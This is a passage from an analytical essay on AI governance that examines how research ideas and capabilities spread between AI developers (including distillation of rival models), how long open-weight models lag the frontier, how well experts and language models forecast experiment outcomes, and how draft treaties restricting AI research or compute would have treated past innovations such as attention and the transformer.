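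Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, as when Dario Amodei took his experience of scaling from Baidu to OpenAI. But hiring doesn't obviously favour the laboratories that are behind, because, as Epoch AI points out, staff also move towards the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

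A rival can also copy an ability without learning the idea behind it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this openly with R1 and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba:

| Model | Weights in use per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Expert science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
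| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation used only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, a tiny amount compared with pre-training, but the smallest models lost most of the mathematical skill.

Developers can also distill a competitor's model by sending it questions and training their own model on the answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

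Anthropic competes with these companies and supports American limits on chip exports, and outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts. Even if the counts are right, they don't measure how much the rivals' models gained. Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a follower use several times less compute, but describes its evidence as patchy.

The last way an idea spreads is that others learn it can work. Before o1, a company that spent heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning would have been taking a risk on weak published results. OpenAI's announcement of o1 alone made the same spending much less risky.

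### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the clearest measure of how long followers take, because their release dates are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score on a combined index of benchmarks to the release of an open-weight model that matched it. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December. The gap grows after each release until the next one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December.

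Other groups find longer gaps using other tests. Epoch AI uses its combined scale, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, cover hacking skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 in five fields, partly with unpublished questions.

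| Measured by | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models of 2026, general ability | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five fields | 8 |

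Much of the spread in these estimates probably comes from the choice of benchmark. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was only about two months behind. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, so I trust the longer figures more as measures of general ability. CAISI has an interest in an American lead, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

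These figures don't directly measure how fast an idea spreads. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, so ideas probably spread faster than the lags suggest.

### How much compute does catching up take?

Followers need less compute than the leader did, but estimates of how much less vary widely. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached 15%, after correction for guessing, fell by a factor of 50, from about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. With small developers included, the factor was close to 8,000.

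If those falls took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, they equal about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. Anson Ho's earlier estimate of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 is only about 2.5-fold a year. The figures conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Ho's estimate covers pre-training, while a developer that is catching up also benefits from post-training and from the outputs of stronger models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of these "teacher models" as part of a developer's own efficiency. The gain shared by the whole field was only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024.

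Some of the 8,000-fold figure is probably illusory as well, because a small model can score well if its developer trained it for that kind of test or if the questions leaked. On competition mathematics, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 186 times as much from their compute as the least efficient tenth, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. The 50-fold figure seems a better guide to what a serious follower can save, though it too comes from one multiple-choice test and a low threshold.

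Catching up with last year's model is much cheaper than matching this year's. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold between the best model of their first period and the best of their last. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap, but doesn't rule it out when there is a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

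### Has secrecy slowed the spread?

Leading laboratories publish less than they did in 2017, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes to commercial interests. In theory, this should slow their followers. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation races and finds that many people can make small improvements when everyone can see the best solution, but outsiders in a closed race have to beat a solution they can't see. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secret methods could slow followers substantially, but argues that they would still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stopped completely.

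So far, there is no clear sign that followers are taking longer to catch up. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed. Over a longer period, followers have sped up. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, and about seven months to match GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

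Secrecy may slow the spread of ideas even if the lag has stayed steady. While the leaders were publishing less, their rivals were learning to train on the outputs of the leaders' models, and the two changes may have cancelled out. It is also much easier to keep a method secret than a result. If a company kept its best model private, rivals couldn't query it, and if the company also said nothing about it, they would have no proof that such a model was possible, but the company would give up the revenue from the model.

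### The time left to act

A government that had waited until o1's release to recognize that reinforcement learning mattered would have had about four months to act before DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, along with its training recipe. Few governments can write a rule in that time, and an international agreement would take far longer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses this case to argue that classifying or restricting information should not be a main strategy outside some extremely narrow and dangerous domains. The argument is strong for ideas whose ingredients are already public, as R1's were, but weaker for ideas that a company has neither published nor announced. An official with access to OpenAI's internal results would have had longer than four months.

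The lag is more useful for preparation than for prevention. AISI describes it as time for defenders to strengthen their systems with the best closed models before similar hacking skills become available without safeguards. That time ends permanently when a developer releases the weights of a model with these skills, because nobody can recall the copies.

Compute spreads more slowly than ideas, so limits on chips or very large training runs can still have an effect after a method is public. Limits on research into the method itself would have had to start earlier, when written-out reasoning was a curiosity and STaR was a weak result on school mathematics. Officials would have had to predict which project would turn out to be important.

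## Can experts or AI models predict a project's results beforehand?

Researchers have begun to test such predictions by collecting forecasts from experts or AI models that have not seen a project's results, then comparing the forecasts with those results. Until recently most of this work concerned grants, medicine and social science, but since 2025 several groups have done it for machine learning.

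Experts or AI models could try to predict whether an experiment will work, how large the gain will be, whether the gain will hold with far more compute, and what other people will build on the result. Nearly all tests of such predictions in machine learning cover the first two, but an idea's importance for AI capabilities depends mostly on the last two.

### Will it work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether specialists and language models could tell which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had won on most of the benchmarks. Twenty-five specialists in language processing judged 45 pairs from descriptions that left out the results. The majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and impressive-looking mathematics often misled them. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1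 that was fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and could look up related papers was right 64.4% of the time.

That is 29 pairs against 22, a difference that could be luck. The evidence that a model can learn the task is firmer, because the same system got 77% on all 1,585 test pairs and 63.6% on ideas from unpublished projects. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. But they asked each question twice, once with the ideas in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score 25% on average, so the untuned model may have had some ability to predict results.

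Language models also did better than neuroscientists at predicting results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) paired 200 journal abstracts with copies whose findings had been changed, and the task was to pick the real one. Experts and models both did badly on *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which covers recent work in physics, chemistry and biology. Many of its 405 questions required a number or a free-form answer.

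| Task | Experts right | Language models right |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two AI ideas, 45 pairs | 48.9% | 64.4% (fine-tuned) |
| Real or altered neuroscience abstract | 63.4% | 81.4% (average of 15) |
| Results in physics, chemistry and biology | about 20% | 14–26% |

A choice between two options is much easier to predict than the answer to an open question, and a research proposal is closer to an open question. A forecaster who knows when to abstain could still be useful. In *SciPredict*, experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they considered least predictable without an experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they judged the outcome to be. In the neuroscience test, both people and models were more accurate when they were more confident. But in *Forecasting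 Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found that confident forecasters were less accurate. Confidence is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy unless someone has checked it on the same kind of question.

### How large will the gain be?

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked three AI models to propose changes to working solutions for eight data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Some changes were meant to improve the score and others to worsen it, and the researchers ran them all. Five models tried to predict each new score from the existing code and the proposed change.

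On the 269 usable ideas, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in effect size. The figures for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, were 69% and 13%. Under a simple statistical model, running only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked first would capture about 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average one and save a lot of compute. However, real proposals rarely include deliberate attempts to do worse, so the direction may be harder to predict in practice.

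Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Any imperfect forecaster will show this pattern, because nobody can tell in advance which of many promising ideas will be the exceptional one. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, however, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (the squared correlation of 0.49 divided by 0.61, the fitted slope of predictions against outcomes). Its forecasts were therefore slightly too bold overall, even though they underestimated the exceptional ideas, which matter most for capabilities.

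AI models forecast results much better when they have records of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours, and had Claude Opus 5 rank untried changes by expected gain. Across five settings, the rank correlation between its ranking and the true one (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings also helped, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison of pre-training experiments.

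Past results alone are not enough to predict new ones, however. A variant of the Muon optimizer had mostly helped in other settings, so a method based on similar past experiments predicted that it would reduce error by 0.018 in one new setting. But the training recipe there already used Muon, and the variant increased error by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted an increase of 0.035 without seeing any records of past experiments, presumably because it took the existing recipe into account.

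In one setting, increasing the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89. A laboratory with years of logs should therefore predict its own results better than an outside official who uses the same AI model without those logs.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, each from the earlier results in its series. Two runs of the same experiment can differ by chance, so they repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each to estimate the lowest possible error. The best models have closed about half the gap between that limit and the error from predicting that the last score will repeat. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030, but that date is a long extrapolation from four tasks.

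Social scientists have more experience with such tests. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects in 70 American survey experiments and were at least as good as human forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation was low for field experiments, which take place in ordinary life. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts and found that people overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast still tracked the real effects well. Expertise in the subject did not improve accuracy. So averaging several informed people's predictions is probably better than asking the leading specialist.

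### Will the gain last with more compute?

None of these machine learning tests measured whether forecasters could predict how a gain would change at a much larger scale. The competition models were small, *TasteVal* allowed 40 hours on one GPU, and the pre-training experiments in Wang's collection used models with only 100 to 190 million weights. Scaling laws help only with methods that developers have already measured at several sizes.

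In the closest test, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*) showed forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, with the settings and code, and had them predict the rest. They scored each forecast from 0 (no better than repeating the last value) to 1 (perfect). On smooth error curves, the best language model scored 0.66, and the best curve-fitting program, which used no information about the experiment beyond the curve, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13, respectively. No method reliably identified the runs that would later fail.

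The same group also trained models with code changes that took effect only after the part of the run the forecasters saw. From a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs, while picking whichever run was ahead was right 46% of the time. This is good evidence that language models can predict things about training that a curve doesn't show. But the test covered later stages of runs of the same size. A direct test of prediction across scale would describe an experiment on a model with a billion weights and have forecasters predict the gain at a hundred billion. Checking the answers would take many very expensive runs.

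### What will others build on?

Forecasters usually measure a paper's later use by its citations. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicted five-year citation counts from a paper's title, abstract and publication date. For papers from 2021, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the actual counts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of two papers will receive more citations. Both methods use finished papers, not proposals.

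Committees of reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) give each grant application a percentile score, where lower is better. In 2015 two economists analysed more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. A score about ten points worse was associated with roughly 15% fewer citations to the resulting papers, even among applicants with similar records, so reviewers were seeing something in the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

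*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant from the more cited half was compared with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

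The two analyses are compatible. Reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can hardly rank the strong ones, much like the conference reviewers in the NeurIPS experiments. Neither analysis covers rejected applications, so they can't show how many important projects the committees turned down.

Citations can also arrive very late. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for those that lay nearly unused for years before a surge. Let *c<sub>t</sub>* be a paper's citations in year *t*, and let *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* be the straight line from its first year to its peak. Their measure is

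*B* = Σ<sub>t</sub> (*ℓ<sub>t</sub>* − *c<sub>t</sub>*) / max(1, *c<sub>t</sub>*)

summed up to the peak year. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and ten in year 10 scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. One whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 10 scores 0. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard way to summarise data, scored 3,978 and took off only in 2002.

Older counts had made papers with delayed recognition look very rare, with one estimate at 1.3 in every 10,000, according to *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between these papers and ordinary ones, so any figure depends on the cutoff chosen. Of their top 15 papers, 11 began to gain recognition between 1997 and 2007, which suggests that changes in what scientists worked on at that time brought attention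 to several of them together.

For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field, so a specialist in that field would have struggled to predict them. The ideas behind current AI were recognized within months or years rather than decades, but the transformer's later uses in images and speech were also outside its first reviewers' expertise.

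### A worked example of screening

Even a skilled reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if important projects are rare. Suppose officials screen 10,000 projects, of which 1 in 500 is important. That makes 20 important projects and 9,980 others. If they catch 70% of the important ones, they flag 14 and miss 6. If they also wrongly flag 10% of the rest, they add 998 false alarms, so 98.6% of the 1,012 flagged projects are false alarms. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how rare important projects are or how well officials would spot them.

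In general, if a share *p* of projects is important and reviewers flag a share *s* of those and *f* of the others, the share of flagged projects that are important is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table varies one assumption at a time, still for 10,000 projects.

| Assumption | Important, flagged | Important, missed | False alarms | False alarms as a share of flagged projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
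| Starting case | 14 | 6 | 998 | 98.6% |
| Reviewers wrongly flag 1%, not 10% | 14 | 6 | 100 | 88% |
| Reviewers catch 95%, not 70% | 19 | 1 | 998 | 98.1% |
| 1 project in 50 is important | 140 | 60 | 980 | 87.5% |
| Reviewers catch 13%, not 70% | 3 | 17 | 998 | 99.7% |

Catching more of the important projects barely changes the share of flags that are false alarms. For half the flags to be right in the starting case, reviewers could wrongly flag only about one in 700 ordinary projects.

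The last row is a rough translation of the NIH result. If scores for important and ordinary projects follow bell curves of equal width, a reviewer who ranks an important project above an ordinary one 54% of the time, and who flags 10% of ordinary projects, catches about 13% of the important ones. To catch 70%, the reviewer would have to rank the pair correctly about 90% of the time. This comparison is harsh on reviewers, since Fang and colleagues looked only at proposals that reviewers already liked, and a hugely important project might stand out more than a well-cited one. Still, 70% is a generous assumption for the example.

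### When AI models do much of the research

AI models could lower the cost of testing a flagged project. In *TasteVal*, models designed the experiments and a fixed coding model ran them. Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the compute, at an average cost of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a small model trained to predict experiment outcomes using at most one-thirteenth of the GPU time that large general-purpose models need. Developers could use such a model to screen many candidates before running any.

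Suppose officials run a pilot on all 1,012 flagged projects, and it confirms 80% of the important ones and 5% of the others. That leaves a manageable list of about 11 important projects and 50 false alarms, but flagging and the pilot together would miss 9 of the original 20 important projects. If half of the important ideas help only at a larger scale, the pilot might confirm only 40% of them, leaving 5 or 6. The early transformer, which only equalled the best recurrent networks, could have failed such a pilot.

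AI models also increase the number of projects to judge. Wang and colleagues observe that research agents already propose experiments faster than anyone can run them. With ten times as many projects and the same share of important ones, officials in the starting case would face 9,980 false alarms and miss 60 important projects. If the extra projects were all routine, the officials would flag about 10,000 projects, of which still only 14 would be important.

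So far, the extra projects look routine. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 solutions that models had submitted, and found no component that was new to the literature. Most of the better solutions combined published techniques. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. This is limited reassurance, because the transformer's first reviewer also saw its novelty mainly in how it combined techniques.

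## What would rules on AI research have caught?

Officials who screen thousands of projects need a rule for what to look for. Several groups that want to slow AI development have drafted such rules, which can be tested against the history of attention, the transformer and later ideas.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants no one to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until it can be done safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and have inspectors monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also restrict research on training general-purpose AI if the new methods would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or greatly reduce the compute needed.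 Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

A permanent office would decide which restricted projects governments should ban and which they should only monitor, and it could revise those decisions as the field changed. Governments would also set up secure channels for reporting accidental restricted discoveries. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a little over four years from now would match a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today.

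An earlier draft treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. Its *Article VIII* covers any improvement to the methods used for leading models that raises their capabilities or efficiency, however slightly, and has no exemption for applications. *Article II* lists the methods covered, including network designs, optimizers, data curation and reinforcement learning algorithms. It excludes methods that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting.

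In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a different approach in *AI 2040*. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough to prepare. Training runs would keep growing, from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>32</sup> in 2035, while governments held back progress in methods so that "the majority of improvement comes from increasing training compute". Nearly all AI research would be public, and governments would review it, discuss anything that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. One critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan contains no actual procedure for making those decisions.

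### Four rules and ten ideas

These proposals combine four simpler rules. A topic rule restricts work on general methods and exempts work on applications. A compute rule covers training runs above a threshold, here 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. An expert rule restricts projects that specialists expect to raise AI capabilities in general, judging before there are any results. A gain rule applies once the first results are in and restricts methods with a large measured advantage.

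The table shows how each rule would probably have treated eight ideas that turned out to matter, then two celebrated ideas that have so far contributed little to leading systems.

| Idea | Topic | Compute | Experts | First results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention for translation (2014) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Adam (2014) | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Transformer (2017) | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
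| GPT-3 (2020) | Flag | Flag | Split | Flag |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| STaR (2022) | Flag | Pass | No record | Pass |
| Chinchilla (2022) | Flag | Flag | No record | Flag |
| Muon (2024) | Flag | Pass | No record | Unclear |
| Capsule networks (2017) | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (2024) | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |

These entries are judgments. The expert column is the least certain because nobody collected forecasts at the time, so most of its entries rest on what colleagues, reviewers and employers did. These people had often already seen results, which should have made it easier for them to recognize an idea's importance.

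Only the topic rule would have caught most of the ideas that mattered, and it would have missed attention, arguably the most important one. The 2014 attention paper tested only translation, so an official applying the MIRI agreement would almost certainly have classed the work as an exempt application. The exemption excludes application research that advances general abilities, but in 2014 nobody knew that attention would do so.

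The transformer is harder to classify. "Attention Is All You Need" tested it on translation and grammar, but proposed it as a replacement for recurrent networks, which many kinds of AI system used. The earlier draft treaty would restrict a new network design like this if officials regarded translation systems as leading models. In 2017 they might well have reserved that label for game-playing programs.

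Chain-of-thought prompting passes the topic rule because the MIRI agreement restricts improvements to training, and the worked examples in a prompt do not train the model. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban would also need to cover advances in how people run trained models. The earlier treaty explicitly excludes prompting, perhaps with good reason, since a ban on phrases such as "Let's think step by step" seems hard to enforce.

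The expert rule does worst. It flags both ideas that were celebrated but proved disappointing, and none of the ideas that mattered, though opinion was divided on GPT-3. This fits specialists' poor record of picking the better of two AI ideas, but a fair test would have asked many experts the same question in advance.

Waiting for results works better, but the rule then acts late. Chain-of-thought prompting roughly tripled PaLM's score on school mathematics, which any official would have noticed, but by then the method was public. The transformer's first results were ambiguous. The base model's compute saving when translating into German was worth roughly one year's progress at the rate that worries MIRI, but the same model did worse than its rivals when translating into French. By late 2018 GPT-1 and BERT had removed the doubt, but Google had released the transformer's code more than a year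 earlier.

Private reporting of accidental discoveries could let officials apply a gain rule sooner, because they would hear of a method before publication. But such reporting depends on researchers knowing what they have found. Bahdanau didn't foresee attention's importance, so he would have had no reason to report it.

The office with power to redraw the boundary looks more useful than any fixed definition. An alert official could have restricted research on attention in July 2015, when Cho and his co-authors predicted wide uses for it, two years before the transformer. But officials would also have been reading similar predictions about neural Turing machines, and would probably have restricted that research too.

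### What a line in FLOP lets through

Barnett, who also co-authored the MIRI agreement, estimated how much compute it took to develop each of the 36 innovations in his catalogue by adding up the training compute for every model reported in the original paper. His estimate for the transformer, including all the ablations, is 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which is 1/250 of the agreement's monitoring threshold.

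The agreement would also let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The last column below applies the same speed to some of Barnett's estimates.

| Innovation | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
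|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 42 minutes |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 10 hours |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 11 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 77 days |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several words ahead) | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 9 months |

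A single H100 could repeat every experiment in the transformer paper in about 11 hours. Of the 36 innovations, 24 needed less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and none needed as much as 10<sup>24</sup>. Nine needed almost no training, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett concludes that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap set at GPT-2's training compute, or under a limit of 8 H100s.

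Almost all the innovations that needed more hardware than that were ways of splitting one training run across many chips. A hardware limit would therefore mostly have blocked innovations that are of little use when large training runs are banned.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and unpublished early trials, so each invention took more compute than they show. They also leave out later work by other people to check that a method still helped at large scale, which is how the transformer's importance became clear. The study covers only pre-training methods used in two open models. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to save compute, and under a cap they would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

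Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of training, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, their median compute would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2028, and caps at that level might begin to slow research. It isn't clear whether new ideas need more compute or whether researchers simply use what they have. Muon is some evidence for the second, since its inventor showed that it worked in runs of under an hour on eight GPUs.

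Judging a threshold set in 2025 by a paper from 2017 is a little unfair. Scher and colleagues chose 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the largest runs today, partly because models of that size have looked harmless so far. The largest translation system on record in 2017 took 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, so an official who used the same fraction then would have set the threshold near 10<sup>17</sup>. The base transformer used almost thirty times that, and every other system in the paper's comparison used at least as much, so the official would have had to monitor the whole field.

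A compute rule is better at catching an idea's later use. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so the MIRI agreement would have required approval and monitoring but not banned it. Inspectors would also have checked that monitored runs used only approved methods, so an unfamiliar network design would have been evidence of restricted research. But GPT-3 came out in 2020, three years after the transformer was published.

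### Does a ban need to know which idea will matter?

The table supports the objection that if nobody can tell which projects will matter, no rule can define them. Scher and colleagues accept a version of this premise. They limit training by compute rather than by capability because, they write, no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. But under their research clause, officials would have to decide whether a method "would significantly increase" capabilities, which is at least as hard to predict.

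The earlier treaty avoids that problem by restricting every improvement. The If Anyone Builds It page *Why a research ban?* defends this broad approach, citing the 2017 transformer paper as an example of what one publication can start and arguing that nobody knows whether superintelligence is one breakthrough away or five. Under a broad ban, a government doesn't have to guess which paper will be as important as that one. According to the page, outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and the police would deal with the rest.

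The 99.9% is a guess, but the history of these ideas somewhat supports the mechanism. Without other organisations' papers, DeepSeek would have had to rediscover most of its catalogued innovations or do without them. Scher and colleagues also point out that most researchers want to work legally and earn a salary. Very few of the inventors in these cases would have worked in secret.

A broad ban would mostly stop research that produces nothing useful. Most published modifications to the transformer bring no improvement in fair tests, so losing them would have done very little harm. The serious harm would be to applications that supporters of both drafts presumably want to keep. DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2 is the kind of science the MIRI agreement encourages, but if a strict ban on general methods had begun in 2014, its designers might not have had the attention mechanism to use.

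The exemption for applications would also let through general methods invented in applied work. Attention came from work on translation, and its forerunner, the soft window, came from work on a program that imitated handwriting. Researchers working on a hard practical problem invent general methods to solve it, often without noticing that they are general. Officials could close this gap only by monitoring applied research as closely as everything else, and the agreement's supporters would then lose their main argument, that the restrictions are narrow.

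The number of people to watch depends on the same choice. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that the main conferences draw about 70,000 people. Watching only the companies would have missed Bahdanau, who was an intern at a university. Seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list, including AdamW, came from universities in Britain, Germany and the United States.

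Governments have tried restricting mathematical ideas before. Scher and colleagues cite the American export rules that held back private use of cryptography until 1996. The rules restrained companies, but they didn't stop Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman from publishing in 1976 the principle of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. In 1996 a federal court in California held that source code is protected speech. Cryptography research was also much easier to recognise than research that advances general AI capability, because the purpose of a cipher is obvious.

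### Would a delayed idea turn up anyway?

If other people were about to have the same idea, a rule that caught the right paper would only delay it. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the effect of such a rule depends on what happens to compute. It reads the MIT experiments as showing that the measured gain from better methods between 2017 and 2025 was about 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but only about 155-fold at a fixed 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

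Forethought concludes from this that governments have less need to ban research if they firmly limit compute, because many improvements would never grow large enough to matter. It also concludes that research bans will work badly if governments let compute grow, because each increase in scale makes good ideas easier to distinguish from well-tuned older methods.

At the slower rate that Forethought calculates for fixed compute, a doubling every 13 months, a run at MIRI's cap would take about seven years to match today's largest runs instead of four. Most of that slower progress came from one invention, the transformer, so the wait would be longer without another as good. The extra years are valuable, but the cap would still become less effective over time, and a government that wanted a delay of decades would also have to limit research or keep lowering the cap.

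The second conclusion is a problem for Plan A, which combines a millionfold increase in training compute with an effort to hold methods back. Its designers would steer companies away from advances that spread easily, such as new network designs, and towards ones that don't, such as large libraries of training exercises and methods that need a lot of compute. The transformer belongs on both lists, because it is a network design that can be described on a page and its advantage grows with compute.

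The history of the field mostly supports Forethought's claim that important ideas are hard to suppress for long. Rival groups were close to attention and residual connections at about the time these were invented, and self-attention was in use before the transformer. If Google had never published the transformer, somebody else would probably have found something similar within a few years.

Muon may fit the theory better than it first appears, even though nine years passed between its 2015 forerunner and a version that developers wanted. Its measured saving is modest and doesn't seem to grow with compute, so larger training runs would not have made the idea more obvious. A ban might delay ideas like this for a long time, though each is worth much less than the transformer.

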